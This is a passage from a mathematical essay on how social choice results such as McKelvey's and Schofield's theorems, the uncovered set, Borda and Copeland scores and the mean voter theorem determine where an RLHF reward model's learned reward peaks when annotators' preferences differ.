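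Miller sketches a short geometric proof of the Euclidean case. It uses the yolk, the smallest circle that intersects every median line. In more dimensions, the yolk is the smallest ball that intersects every median hyperplane. Let $c$ be its centre and $r$ its radius. The radius is zero exactly when all median lines pass through one point, so it is positive when there is no unbeaten point. At least three median lines are then tangent to the yolk and enclose it, since otherwise a smaller circle would intersect every median line.

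Start from any point $x$. However $x$ lies relative to $c$, at least one of the tangent lines has both points on the same side and is at least as far from $x$ as from $c$. Let $s$ be its distance from $x$, so $s \ge r$, and let $x'$ be the mirror image of $x$ in this line. Every point between $x$ and $x'$ beats $x$, because it is closer to the majority whose ideal points lie on the line or beyond it. By Pythagoras's theorem,

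$$\lVert x'-c\rVert^2 = \lVert x-c\rVert^2 + 4rs.$$

A vote for a point just short of $x'$ therefore moves the outcome away from the centre, and can raise its squared distance from the centre by almost $4r^2$ or more. Repeated votes can move the outcome from $x$ as far out as one likes. Once it is far enough away, any chosen target $y$ beats it in a single vote.

In example two, the yolk is the circle inscribed in the triangle, with centre (1,1) and radius 1. Four votes starting from the centre can produce a striking result. Coordinates measure differences from A's ideal response, so they can be negative.

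| Vote | New response | Who prefers it to the last one | Distance from (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1) | | 0 |
| 1 | (2.1, 2.5) | B and C | 1.86 |
| 2 | (−2, 2.5) | A and C | 3.35 |
| 3 | (−2, −2.4) | A and B | 4.53 |
| 4 | (4.5, 6.4) | B and C | 6.44 |

All three annotators like the final response less than the one they started with. It is 7.8 units from A's ideal point, compared with 1.4 for (1,1). A developer who kept a single best response and replaced it whenever a majority preferred a challenger could end up here, or almost anywhere else, depending on the order of the challengers. A reward model pools its comparisons, so it doesn't move from one response to the next in this way, but this example still has no majority winner.

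Cycles either don't occur at all or cover the whole space. Cohen and Matthews (1980), in *Constrained Plott equilibria, directional equilibria and global cycling sets*, explain both halves of this result by the fact that voters are rarely arranged symmetrically enough. If the points reachable from $x$ didn't cover the whole space, they would have a boundary. Matthews (1978) shows that at every point on this boundary, the directions in which people want to move would have to satisfy a pairing condition much like Plott's. This condition is hard to satisfy at one point, let alone along an entire boundary.

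### Schofield's theorem about gradual change

McKelvey's sequences may jump across the space. In 1978, Norman Schofield asked what happens if the outcome has to move continuously and some majority must always favour the direction of travel, though the majority may change along the way. As Matthews states it, the central condition holds at a point if, for every direction, a majority favours some small move at 90 degrees or more to it. The moves that majorities favour therefore don't all point to the same side. Schofield proved that a continuous path of this kind leads from such a point to every point nearby. If all the points that meet the condition form a connected region, a path leads from any of them to any other.

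The two theorems differ in two dimensions, though people often treat them as a single "chaos theorem". With Euclidean preferences, McKelvey's cycles cover the whole plane, but Schofield's condition holds only in a bounded region, which in example two is the inside of the triangle ABC. At any point outside the triangle, every direction that a majority favours leads at least partly towards the same annotator's ideal point. The four-vote path in the table leaves the triangle only by jumping over median lines. Miller explains that if each move had to be gradual, the majority behind it would stop supporting it at the median line.

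More dimensions remove this restraint. According to Schofield's *Generic Instability of Majority Rule* (1983), there is almost never an unbeaten point in two or more dimensions when the number of voters is odd, and in three or more there are almost always cycles that pass arbitrarily close to every point. In four or more dimensions, a majority path connects any two points in the cycling region. With an even number of voters, each of these thresholds is one dimension higher. Jeffrey Banks later found an error in proofs by Schofield and McKelvey about how many dimensions it takes for unbeaten points to disappear, and Saari derived the exact values. For simple majority rule, these match the thresholds of two dimensions for an odd number of voters and three for an even number.

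### Why moving outwards is slow

The theorems show that a majority path exists, but not that it is short. After one of the five annotators moved by one unit, (0,0) could be beaten, and by McKelvey's theorem a majority path led from any point to any other. But the yolk of the new arrangement has a radius of only about 0.25, while the outer ideal points are about 10 from the centre. This small radius constrains majority rule nearly as tightly as an unbeaten point would.

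To see how, suppose $y$ beats $x$. Let $\ell$ be the distance between them, $d$ the distance from $x$ to the yolk's centre, and $D$ the distance from $y$ to the centre. Measure positions along the line from $x$ (at 0) to $y$ (at $\ell$). The median line at right angles to this one crosses it at $\ell/2$ or beyond, since otherwise a majority would be closer to $x$. The yolk touches the median line, so the position $t$ of the centre, measured in the same direction, is at least $\ell/2 - r$. By Pythagoras again,

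$$D^2 - d^2 = (\ell - t)^2 - t^2 = \ell^2 - 2\ell t \;\le\; 2r\ell.$$

The direct route from $x$ to $y$ is no longer than the route through the centre, so $\ell \le D + d$. Substituting this and dividing both sides by $D + d$ gives

$$D - d \le 2r.$$

Therefore $x$ beats every point that is more than two yolk radii ($2r$) further from the centre than $x$ is. This also completes the proof of McKelvey's theorem, because it guarantees that the target $y$ can beat a sufficiently distant point in one vote. In the five-annotator example, a response 5 units from the centre beats every response more than about 5.5 units from the centre.

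Feld and colleagues use such bounds to work out what someone who controls the agenda can achieve. One vote can bring the outcome to the centre from any point more than $2r$ away, and at most two votes can move it from any point to any other point closer to the centre. Moving the outcome outwards is harder, because $k$ votes can increase its distance from the centre by at most $2kr$. With the five annotators, going from the centre to a response 10 units away would take at least 20 votes. A path that comes close to the maximum also has to swing from one side of the centre to the other in ever larger jumps.

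Procedural rules also restrict the agenda setter. If the existing option enters the final vote, as in ordinary parliamentary procedure, the outcome must beat it directly, so it cannot be more than $2r$ further out. If voters know the whole agenda in advance and vote strategically, the limit is $4r$. Unlimited control, as McKelvey describes it, requires an agenda setter who knows everyone's preferences, and voters who judge each pair sincerely without looking ahead and are willing to switch for the slightest improvement.

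Limiting the size of each change has an especially strong effect. Feld and colleagues give figures for a yolk of radius 1 when each proposal must be within 6 units of the current one.

| Current distance from centre | Greatest distance after one vote | Gain as a share of the usual maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.000 | 100% |
| 3 | 4.583 | 79% |
| 5 | 6.083 | 54% |
| 7 | 7.810 | 41% |
| 10 | 10.583 | 29% |
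| 15 | 15.395 | 20% |
| 30 | 30.199 | 10% |

With $r = 1$ and $\ell = 6$, the inequality above limits the increase in squared distance to 12 per vote, which is why each entry in the second column is $\sqrt{d^2+12}$. Going from 10 to 30 units from the centre would take at least 67 votes, compared with 10 if there were no limit on step size. The entries are upper bounds on how far one vote can move outward. Feld and colleagues suspected, but did not prove, that in two dimensions a limit on step size eventually stops outward movement altogether.

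These results are more reassuring when the yolk is small relative to the spread of ideal points. In example two it is large. The centre is only about 1.4 units from A's ideal point, so the region within two yolk radii of the centre covers much of the triangle, and majority rule does little to identify the best response within it. In simulations that Miller reviews, the yolk usually shrinks as the number of voters grows, but it can stay large if the voters form clusters.

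### The uncovered set

If every response loses to another, we can still look for reasonable candidates under majority rule. A response $x$ *covers* $y$ if it beats $y$ and everything that $y$ beats. A group that decides by majority then has little reason to choose $y$ when $x$ is available. The uncovered set contains the responses that no other response covers. If there are no ties, an uncovered response $y$ beats every other response $x$ either directly or in two steps, by beating a response that beats $x$. Otherwise, $x$ would cover $y$.

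The size of the yolk also limits the uncovered set. If $y$ is more than $4r$ further from the centre than $x$ is, then $x$ beats $y$ by the previous result. Any $z$ that $y$ beats is at most $2r$ closer to the centre than $y$ is, so $z$ is more than $2r$ further out than $x$, and $x$ beats $z$ too. Hence $x$ covers $y$. The centre of the yolk therefore covers everything more than $4r$ away from it, so the uncovered set lies within $4r$ of the centre.

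For the five annotators after the shift, the uncovered set is therefore within about one unit of the centre. In example two, the bound gives a circle of radius 4, which contains the whole triangle. This adds no information, because the uncovered set always lies inside the Pareto set, which here is the triangle. The bound is usually larger than necessary. Miller computed the uncovered set for many arrangements of ideal points and found that its edge was generally about 2 to 2.5 yolk radii from the centre.

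Unlike the set of unbeaten points, the uncovered set is never empty in this setting, and if there is a Condorcet winner, that point is its only member. The uncovered set also changes gradually when the winner disappears. Banks, Duggan and Le Breton (2003), in *Social Choice and Electoral Competition in the General Spatial Model*, consider ideal points drawn at random from a symmetric distribution. Any finite sample will almost certainly have no unbeaten point, but as the sample grows, the uncovered set shrinks towards the centre of the distribution. Majority rule can therefore narrow the choice to a small region even when no point is unbeaten.

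### What committees do in the laboratory

Several theoretical models of strategic voting and electoral competition predict outcomes in the uncovered set, but laboratory experiments give a more direct test. In a 1978 experiment by Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott, small committees chose a point in a plane by majority vote. Fiorina and Plott compared the results with 16 theories and rejected 12. In the series with no unbeaten point, the outcomes still clustered together, and Fiorina and Plott suspected that some undiscovered theory would explain them. Bianco, Kam and colleagues report in *The uncovered set and its applications* that 12 of the 15 outcomes in that series fell inside the uncovered set, which researchers could by then map by computer.

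They also describe 103 sessions of their own. Each participant had an ideal point and earned less money the further the final outcome was from it. Voting began at a point outside the Pareto set. A randomly chosen participant proposed an alternative, the group voted on it, and this continued until a majority voted to stop.

| Group | Sessions | Outcomes in the uncovered set | Including near misses |
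|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people, first arrangement | 28 | 28 (100%) | 28 (100%) |
| 5 people, second arrangement | 28 | 17 (61%) | 21 (75%) |
| 35 people, first arrangement | 25 | 10 (40%) | 16 (64%) |
| 35 people, second arrangement | 22 | 10 (45%) | 13 (59%) |

Overall, 63% of outcomes were in the uncovered set, or 76% counting near misses. The second row is better evidence than the perfect score in the first, because the uncovered set took up only 18% of the Pareto set, compared with 64% in the first row, and still contained most outcomes. In the larger groups, which could communicate little or not at all, fewer than half the outcomes were strictly inside the uncovered set. Bianco and colleagues call the results "resounding" support for the uncovered set, which overstates the figures for large groups. The experiments do show that groups without a majority winner tend to end up in a central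 region, even when anyone may propose anything.

A rival theory predicts that outcomes gather around the "strong point", the point beaten by the smallest area of alternatives and the spatial counterpart of the Copeland winner. Bianco and colleagues tested this by dividing the plane into four quadrants around the strong point. If outcomes were centred on it, each quadrant should contain about a quarter of them. Instead, quadrants that contained more of the uncovered set also contained more of the outcomes. Since the strong point always lies in the uncovered set, the two theories predict the same general region and differ only on how outcomes spread within it.

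### Requiring more than a simple majority

Another way to obtain an unbeaten response is to make it harder to replace the existing one. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, worked out how large a majority this takes. Suppose there are $n$ voters and the options form a closed, bounded and convex region of $m$ dimensions. A rule that requires $k$ votes to replace an option has an unbeaten option for every set of continuous and convex preferences exactly when

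$$k > \frac{m}{m+1}\,n.$$

Example two shows why two-thirds is not enough in a plane. No point lies on all three sides of the triangle, so any point can be moved to the nearest place on a side it is not on, and the two annotators at the ends of that side will prefer the new point. The same argument works in three dimensions for a tetrahedron with a quarter of the annotators at each corner. Every point is off at least one face, and the three-quarters of annotators at the corners of that face would prefer the nearest point on it.

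The required majority soon approaches unanimity as the number of dimensions grows. It is more than half in one dimension, more than two-thirds in two and more than 90% in ten. Greenberg also derives a version for a finite list of $T$ options that people may rank in any order. The majority must then exceed $(T-1)/T$, which is 99% for 100 responses and two-thirds for three. Two-thirds is also the share behind each preference in Condorcet's cycle. A rule this demanding leaves many options unbeaten at once. With the three annotators of example two, it requires unanimity, so every response in the triangle is unbeaten and the group keeps whichever one it started with.

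Greenberg's condition covers the worst possible arrangement of preferences, and most arrangements are less demanding. Saari shows that with Euclidean preferences, an annotator's ideal point can be unbeaten, and stay unbeaten after any small shift in preferences, if there are at most $2k - n$ dimensions. With 100 annotators and a threshold of 67 votes, Greenberg's theorem guarantees an unbeaten response only in one or two dimensions, but ideal points that are unbeaten in Saari's stable sense can exist in up to 34. In papers of 1988 and 1991, the economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff proved that a 64% majority threshold guarantees an unbeaten point in any number of dimensions if the logarithm of the density of ideal points is concave. Normal distributions and uniform distributions over convex regions have this property, but populations split into well-separated clusters do not.

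Crès and Tvede (2025), in *Existence of majority equilibria with non-ordered preferences*, keep the majority threshold at one half but change the assumption about voters. Their voters may find two options hard to compare, or may favour the existing one unless a rival is clearly better. In one version of the model, voters have Euclidean preferences but support an alternative only if it is enough of an improvement to justify considering it. The theorem then implies that an unbeaten option exists in any number of dimensions if people vote for a change only when it cuts the distance to their ideal point by more than about 29%. In two dimensions, just over 13% is enough. Majority cycles in the standard model therefore depend partly on people acting on small differences. Feld and Grofman, in *Stability induced by no quibbling*, reach a similar conclusion about rules that require each new proposal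 to differ sufficiently from the current one.

All of these remedies favour the status quo, which makes sense for a constitution or a budget but less so for a set of candidate responses that doesn't include one. Feld and Grofman's *Borda count in n dimensional issue space* instead considers picking the point with the highest Borda count when majority rule gives no clear answer. Under the idealised conditions, a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss gives that point the highest reward, whether or not a majority winner exists.

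## Where in the space of responses does the learned reward peak?

The point with the highest Borda score has a simple geometric description when annotators compare responses spread evenly over the space. Feld and Grofman (1988), in *The Borda count in n-dimensional issue space*, proved that in $n$ dimensions it is the point $y$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert y - v_i\rVert^n,$$

where the $v_i$ are the annotators' ideal points. Under the idealised conditions, the learned reward peaks there too. Because the number of dimensions appears as an exponent, the same annotators can produce a different optimum when responses vary in more ways.

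### The proof

Take one annotator and one response $y$. With Euclidean preferences, the responses that this annotator prefers to $y$ are those closer to $v_i$ than $y$ is. If $d$ is the distance from $v_i$ to $y$, they fill a segment of length $2d$ on a line, a disc of area $\pi d^2$ in a plane, and in general a ball of volume $c_n d^n$, where $c_n$ depends only on $n$. When the comparison responses come evenly from a region of volume $V$, the chance that one of them falls in this ball is $c_n d^n/V$. Averaging over $N$ annotators gives

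$$\text{Borda}(y) = 1 - \frac{c_n}{NV}\sum_i \lVert y-v_i\rVert^n,$$

which is highest where the sum is lowest.

The formula assumes that the region contains all of these balls. Feld and Grofman show that the region only needs to include, around each ideal point, a ball that reaches the most distant other ideal point. The best response must lie in the Pareto set, which is the convex hull of the ideal points. For any response in the hull, each annotator's ball is no bigger than the one already included around their ideal point.

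For the seven annotators in example one, the region on a line runs from −20 to 40. To cover it, they would have to see some responses that are less cautious than one that just leaves out caveats, such as a reply urging the user to take a risk, and others that are far more cautious than anyone wants. A narrower or uneven selection of responses can move the peak.

### How the number of dimensions moves the peak

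On a line, the formula puts the peak at the point with the smallest sum of distances to the ideal points. This is the median, because a step away from it lengthens more distances than it shortens. Borda and majority rule therefore choose the same point. In a plane, the peak minimises the sum of squared distances, so it is the mean. As the number of dimensions $n$ increases, the largest distances count for more. When $n$ grows without limit, the $n$th root of the sum approaches the largest distance, so the peak approaches the centre of the smallest ball that encloses all the ideal points.

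Example one shows how much difference this makes. Four annotators have their ideal point at 0 on the caution scale, two at 10 and one at 20. Suppose that responses also vary in length and formality, but all seven annotators want 200 words in a neutral tone. The ideal points still lie on a line, and so does the peak, but the line now sits in a space of three dimensions. The peak is the value of $x$ that minimises

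$$4x^n + 2\,\lvert 10-x\rvert^n + (20-x)^n.$$

| Dimensions in which responses vary | Position of the peak |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.71 |
| 3 | 6.90 |
| 10 | 9.23 |
| 100 | 9.93 |

The annotators' preferences are the same in every row. Four of the seven want 0, so 0 beats every other response in a majority vote, however many dimensions there are. Everybody agrees on the added dimensions, yet adding them moves the peak almost to 10.

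The annotator at 20 is responsible for most of this movement. Moving a response from 0 to 5.71 brings it 29% closer to that annotator's ideal point. This reduces the set of responses the annotator would prefer to it by 29% on a line, 49% in a plane and 97% in ten dimensions. The four annotators at 0 like the new response less, but in ten dimensions they still prefer it to nearly everything else they might see, because a ball of radius 5.71 has about 1/276,000 of the volume of a ball of radius 20.

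Sheer numbers count for less as well. In ten dimensions the two annotators at 10 have almost no influence, and the peak is close to

$$x = \frac{20}{1+4^{1/(n-1)}}.$$

The four-to-one advantage of 0 over 20 affects the peak only through $4^{1/9}$, which is about 1.17. If the number of annotators who wanted 0 rose from four to 400, the peak would be at 6.79, still about a third of the way from 0 to the one annotator at 20, even though the mean of the 403 ideal points would be 0.10.

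In many dimensions, the peak comes close to minimising the greatest distance from any annotator, which might appeal to someone who cares most about the worst-off annotator. But this property depends on how many ways the responses happen to vary, and it would disappear if the same people compared responses that differed only in caution.

The effect is limited in practice because a dimension counts fully toward the exponent only if the comparison responses spread along it about as widely as the distances between annotators and responses. If all the responses have nearly the same length, length adds almost nothing. The differences in Borda score can also be tiny. Suppose the comparison responses fill a ten-dimensional ball of radius 30 centred on 10. The response at 0 then wins 99.75% of its comparisons and the response at the peak wins more than 99.99%, because most of the other responses are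 bad in several ways at once. A developer would need a great many comparisons to detect this difference.

In example two, with ideal points A = (0,0), B = (4,0) and C = (0,3), the peak in the plane is the mean, (1.33, 1.00). If responses also varied in many other ways on which the three annotators agreed, the peak would move towards (2, 1.5), the midpoint between B and C, which is 2.5 units from all three ideal points. Moving there would increase A's distance from the peak from 1.67 to 2.5 and reduce B's from 2.85 to 2.5.

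### The average annotator

In two dimensions, the formula determines the whole ranking as well as the winner. Let $\bar v$ be the mean of the ideal points. For any response $y$,

$$\sum_i \lVert y-v_i\rVert^2 = \sum_i \lVert \bar v-v_i\rVert^2 + N\lVert y-\bar v\rVert^2.$$

Only the last term depends on $y$, so the Borda score falls at the same rate in every direction from the mean. The reward model therefore ranks responses exactly as a person with Euclidean preferences and an ideal point at $\bar v$ would. Such a person may not exist, and in example one nobody's ideal point is near 5.71.

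Most annotators can also prefer another response to the mean of their ideal points. Take the earlier group of five with ideal points at (0,0), (10,0), (−10,0), (0,10) and (0,−10), and move the annotator at (10,0) to (60,0). This annotator is still directly opposite the one at (−10,0), so (0,0) still beats every other response. But the mean moves to (10,0), which four of the five annotators like less than (0,0). Feld and Grofman similarly point out that adding two voters on opposite sides of the yolk's centre, at unequal distances, leaves the yolk almost where it was but can shift the Borda winner to any part of the convex hull.

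How unpopular the mean can be depends on how ideal points are distributed. The 64% majority theorem from the previous section identifies an unbeaten point, and *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) shows that this point is the mean voter's favourite. The theorem does not cover the five annotators because one of them is so far from the others, and 80% of them prefer (0,0) to the mean. A developer who knew roughly how opinion was distributed could use the theorem to judge whether a reward peak at the mean was close to a majority choice.

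### Annotators who choose noisily

So far, every annotator has always picked the closer response. Suppose instead that annotator $i$ has the quadratic utility $u_i(y) = -\lVert y-v_i\rVert^2$ and prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

$$P_i(y\succ y') = \sigma\big(\kappa\,[u_i(y)-u_i(y')]\big).$$

Each person now follows a Bradley-Terry model of their own, and $\kappa$ measures how consistently they choose. A very large $\kappa$ brings back the earlier case. When $\kappa$ is very small, the noise is strong and all the probabilities are near one half. The logistic function is nearly straight there, with $\sigma(t)\approx \tfrac12+\tfrac t4$, so averaging over annotators gives

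$$P(y\succ y') \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac{\kappa}{4}\big[\bar u(y)-\bar u(y')\big],$$

where $\bar u$ is the annotators' average utility. The Borda score now rises and falls with $\bar u(y)$. By the identity in the last section, average quadratic utility is highest at the mean. In the limit of strong noise, the peak is therefore the mean of the ideal points in any number of dimensions, and it doesn't depend on which responses annotators compare. The margins are also differences between scores, so their cyclic part vanishes in this approximation.

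On a line, strong noise moves the peak in example one from 0 to 5.71. Without noise, four of the seven annotators choose 0 over 5.71. With $\kappa = 0.001$, the four annotators at 0 see little difference between the two responses and choose 0 only 50.8% of the time. The two at 10 choose 5.71 with probability 52.0%, and the one at 20, whose preference is strongest, does so with probability 54.9%. In total, 50.8% of the choices favour 5.71. With noise, annotators choose more reliably when their preferences are stronger, so their choices carry information about preference strength. This information is missing when everyone always picks the closer response.

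The conditions for this result are demanding:

- At $\kappa = 0.001$, the annotator at 20 picks their own ideal response over the one at 0 only 60% of the time. Many developers would consider such labels close to useless.
- Everyone must be equally consistent. If the four annotators at 0 were half as consistent as the others, their ideal points would get half the weight and the peak would move to 8.
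- Utility must be quadratic. If it fell in proportion to distance, the strong-noise peak would be the point with the smallest total distance to the ideal points, which in example one is 0.

### Mean voters in elections

Political scientists arrived at the mean in a similar way when they added chance to models of elections. *Candidate Objectives and Electoral Equilibrium* (Duggan, 2004) surveys these results. Two candidates each choose a position to maximise their expected votes. Voters compare the positions, but each voter also has a random bias for or against one of the candidates. If the candidates reach an equilibrium inside the policy space, both take the position that maximises the sum of the voters' utilities. With quadratic utilities, this position is the mean of the voters' ideal points, a result known as the mean voter theorem.

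The theorem goes back to the political scientist Melvin Hinich. The subtitle of Hinich (1977), *Equilibrium in spatial voting*, is "the median voter result is an artifact". Duggan explains that this goes too far, because the theorem describes an equilibrium if there is one, and with only a little noise there is none in which each candidate takes a definite position. If candidates may randomise, there is an equilibrium, and on a line their positions concentrate around the median as the noise disappears. Elections on a line therefore show the same pattern as reward models, with the median at the low-noise extreme and the mean at the other. But a reward model has no competitor, so it can have a peak without an equilibrium.

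Duggan also warns against reading much into the word "utilitarian" here. The utilities come from the choice probabilities, and what makes them comparable between people is an assumption about the noise, which has no special moral basis. A variant by the economists Peter Coughlin and Shmuel Nitzan illustrates the problem. Their voters have positive utilities and choose $y$ over $y'$ with probability

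$$\frac{u_i(y)}{u_i(y)+u_i(y')}.$$

In equilibrium, both candidates maximise the product of the utilities instead of the sum. The voters' choice probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry formula with $\log u_i$ as the reward, and Duggan shows that taking logarithms turns one model into the other. So whether noisy labels lead to the greatest sum or the greatest product depends on which quantity one calls utility.

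Models of multiparty elections show how strong the noise has to be. *The Mean Voter Theorem* (Schofield, 2007) derives a necessary condition for parties to converge on the mean when voters also judge the quality of party leaders. The party with the least popular leader has reason to leave the mean if the weight voters give to distance, multiplied by the variance of their ideal points, is too large (Schofield and Ozdemir, 2008, *Political Bargaining under Democracy and Autocracy*). The condition failed for Israel's 1996 election, and simulated equilibria placed the parties with the least popular leaders far from the centre. The same two quantities determine whether the strong-noise approximation applies to reward models. The more widely annotators' ideal points are spread, the noisier their choices must be for the reward to peak at the mean.

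### Majority labels

Developers sometimes collect several judgements of each pair of responses and train only on the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems use such labels. The algebra behind the Borda theorem implies that the reward model then ranks responses by Copeland score. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) recommends this procedure because it puts a Condorcet winner first whenever one exists.

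Xiao and colleagues also argue that ordinary RLHF often achieves the same thing by accident. Labels are expensive, so each pair of responses usually gets only one, which leaves a clear winner in the data. The reward model then ranks first any response that won all its recorded comparisons. They see this as an explanation of RLHF's practical success.

This is correct about the recorded labels, but each label is one person's opinion and may not match the majority's. In the earlier example, three of the five annotators rank the responses $x, y, z$ and two rank them $y, z, x$, so $x$ is the Condorcet winner. Suppose that an annotator is drawn at random, independently, to label each pair. Response $x$ wins both its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. Response $y$, the Borda winner, always beats $z$ and beats $x$ with probability 40%, so it is more likely than $x$ to come first. In the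 remaining 24% of cases the three labels form a cycle. On average $y$ wins 1.4 comparisons and $x$ wins 1.2, in proportion to their Borda points. Single labels from a varied group are therefore a small sample of the Borda count, and only a real majority vote on each pair produces the Copeland ranking.

### Where majority labels put the peak

In a plane with evenly spread comparison responses, a response has a high Copeland score if only a small area of other responses beats it. The strong point is the point that minimises this area. Owen and Shapley (1989), in *Optimal location of candidates in ideological space*, describe it as the position least likely to lose a two-party election and prove that it is a weighted average of the voters' ideal points. Each voter's weight is the probability of being pivotal, which means having the median ideal point when all the ideal points are projected onto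 a line in a random direction.

Godfrey, in *Computation of the Shapley-Owen Power Index in Two Dimensions*, sets out the calculation. Let $u(\theta)$ be the unit vector at angle $\theta$, and let $m(\theta)$ be the median of the ideal points' projections onto it. Starting from $y$, move a distance $t$ in the direction $u(\theta)$. A majority prefers the new point as long as the halfway mark falls short of the median projection, that is, as long as

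$$t < 2\big(m(\theta)-y\cdot u(\theta)\big).$$

If the right side is negative, the points that beat $y$ lie in the opposite direction instead. Adding up the area over half a turn gives

$$W(y) = 2\int_0^{\pi}\big(m(\theta)-y\cdot u(\theta)\big)^2\,d\theta.$$

This is a quadratic function of $y$. Since $\int_0^\pi (y\cdot u)^2\,d\theta = \tfrac{\pi}{2}\lVert y\rVert^2$, completing the square yields

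$$W(y) = W(s) + \pi\lVert y-s\rVert^2, \qquad s = \frac{2}{\pi}\int_0^\pi m(\theta)\,u(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

Integration by parts turns $s$ into $\sum_i \varphi_i v_i$, where $\varphi_i$ is the share of directions in which annotator $i$ is the median. The area of the region of responses that beat a given response therefore grows with the square of that response's distance from $s$. Majority labels, like individual labels, thus rank responses as a single annotator would, but that annotator's ideal point is the strong point instead of the mean. In $n$ dimensions the square in the integral becomes an $n$th power, so both this simple average and the mean for individual labels are specific to the plane.

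For three annotators, the weights are proportional to the angles of the triangle formed by their ideal points (Feld, Godfrey and Grofman, 2014, *The Shapley–Owen Value and the Strength of Small Winsets*). In example two the angles are 90° at A, 36.9° at B and 53.1° at C, which gives weights of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30. The strong point is therefore about (0.82, 0.89).

With individual labels, the peak was at (1.33, 1.00). Majority labels move it closer to A and C and away from B, the annotator furthest from the other two. The responses that beat the strong point cover an area of 2.07 square units, compared with 2.94 for the mean. But the strong point's total squared distance from the annotators is larger, at 17.5 compared with 16.7. The choice of labelling procedure is therefore also a choice between a smaller area and a smaller total squared distance.

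| Labels | Example one, on a line | Example one, in a plane | Example two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual, without noise | 0 | 5.71 | (1.33, 1.00) |
| Individual, in the strong-noise limit | 5.71 | 5.71 | (1.33, 1.00) |
| Majority vote on each pair | 0 | 0 | (0.82, 0.89) |

Majority labels give more weight to centrally placed annotators than to distant ones. An annotator who is the median in every direction gets all the weight. In the group of five, the annotator at (0,0) is the median in every direction, even after another member moves out to (60,0). If the annotator at (10,0) moves to (10,1) instead, no response is unbeaten any longer, but the central annotator is still pivotal in about 97% of directions. The strong point shifts by only 0.02, compared with 0.2 for the mean. For this reason, *Stability and Centrality of Legislative Choice in the Spatial Context* (Grofman, Owen and colleagues,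 1987) calls the Copeland winner a "near-core" outcome, where the core is the set of unbeaten points.

Computing the weights for a large group used to be impractical. *Applications of Shapley-Owen Values and the Spatial Copeland Winner* (Godfrey, Grofman and Feld, 2011) presents an algorithm that can compute them for a legislature the size of the US House of Representatives. To use it for a reward model, a developer would first have to estimate each annotator's ideal point.

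### A winner whose reward has no limit

When annotators compare a finite list of responses and each pair is given the majority's label, the Bradley-Terry loss has no minimum if there is a Condorcet winner. Such a response wins every majority vote, which violates Ford's condition for a finite fit. This is also the case in which majority labels are most attractive, because there is a clear majority winner.

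The penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y r(y)^2$ from earlier restores a finite fit and keeps the Copeland order if all pairs appear equally often, but the gaps between rewards then depend on $\lambda$. In the group of five with rankings $x, y, z$ and $y, z, x$, training on one majority label per pair gives a gap between $x$ and $y$ of 1.76 when $\lambda = 0.1$ and 3.39 when $\lambda = 0.01$. The reward model then predicts that 85% or 97% of annotators, respectively, prefer $x$ to $y$, when the true figure is 60%. A developer who takes majority votes therefore gets the majority's favourite at the top of the ranking, but the rewards don't reliably show how strongly to prefer it.

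### When all the peaks coincide

The peaks coincide if the ideal points are symmetric about a centre $c$, meaning that every ideal point $v$ other than $c$ is paired with one at $2c-v$, the same distance from $c$ on the opposite side.

For individual labels without noise, the sum of distances to the power $n$ has the same value at $y$ and at its mirror image $2c-y$. The sum is also convex, so its value at their midpoint, $c$, is no higher than at $y$. No response therefore has a lower sum than $c$. This holds for every $n$, so adding dimensions no longer moves the peak. The centre $c$ is also the mean, so it is the strong-noise peak. Any line or hyperplane through $c$ has equally many ideal points on each side, so $c$ is unbeaten under majority rule. If the number of annotators is odd, one of them must have $c$ as their ideal point, and $c$ beats every other response. The region of responses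 that beat $c$ then has zero area, so $c$ is also the strong point.

Plott's condition for a majority winner is weaker, since it requires the annotators in each pair to lie in opposite directions from the winner but not at equal distances. The annotator at (60,0) met that condition and still pulled the mean away from the majority winner.

The learned reward can peak far from the majority winner even when annotators' ideal points are almost symmetric. Suppose 999 annotators have ideal points divided equally between −10, 0 and 10 on a line, and one more has an ideal point at 100. The majority winner is 0. With noiseless individual labels, the reward peaks at the mean, 0.1, in a plane, but at about 27.7 in ten dimensions, which is further out than every ideal point except the one at 100.

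## Can the choice of which responses are compared move the peak?

An election's agenda is the set of options people vote on and the order in which those options are compared. In RLHF, the comparison distribution plays the same role. Developers shape it when they choose which language models write the candidate responses or which candidates to discard. Most of the peaks in the last section depend on the assumption that the compared responses are spread evenly over a wide region. A different spread can move the peak even when nobody's preferences change, which is an example of agenda dependence.

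### Trimming the range

In example one, four annotators have their ideal point at 0 on the caution scale, two at 10 and one at 20. Suppose the comparison responses are spread evenly from −20 to 40. A response's Borda score then depends on how much of the scale each annotator prefers to it, and the smaller the total across the seven annotators, the higher the score. For the response at 0 the total is 80, because the two annotators at 10 each prefer the 20 units between 0 and 20, and the annotator at 20 prefers the 40 between 0 and 40. For the response at 10 the total is 100. The reward peaks at 0, the majority winner.

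Now suppose the developer discards every response outside the range from 0 to 20 before annotation starts. This moves the peak to 10, even though none of the discarded responses could have won. All seven annotators prefer 0 to any response below it and 20 to any response above it.

| Range of comparison responses | Total for 0 | Total for 10 | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 to 40 | 80 | 100 | 0 |
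| 0 to 20 | 60 | 50 | 10 |

Each of the four annotators at 0 prefers the responses between −10 and 0 to the response at 10. Discarding these responses removes much of the largest group's opposition to 10 from the data. It takes 40 off the total for 10 and nothing off the total for 0. Extending the range just 2.5 units beyond both 0 and 20 makes the two responses tie, and extending it further makes 0 win again.

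Feld and Grofman published a similar example in which the last voter is at 15 and the alternatives run from 0 to 15. They state that the Borda winner moves to 10, but by their own measure 0 and 10 both total 45, so the two tie. Their general point still holds, as the version with the last annotator at 20 shows. They concluded that people should use the Borda count only where the set of alternatives is unambiguous, which the set of possible answers to a prompt is not.

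### Choosing the opponents

The effect of any change in the comparison distribution $D$ follows from the definition of the Borda score:

$$\text{Borda}(x)-\text{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[P(x\succ z)-P(y\succ z)\big].$$

A developer can help $x$ against $y$ by showing annotators more responses $z$ against which $x$ does better than $y$ does. Feld and Grofman note that $x$ doesn't have to beat $z$ for this to work.

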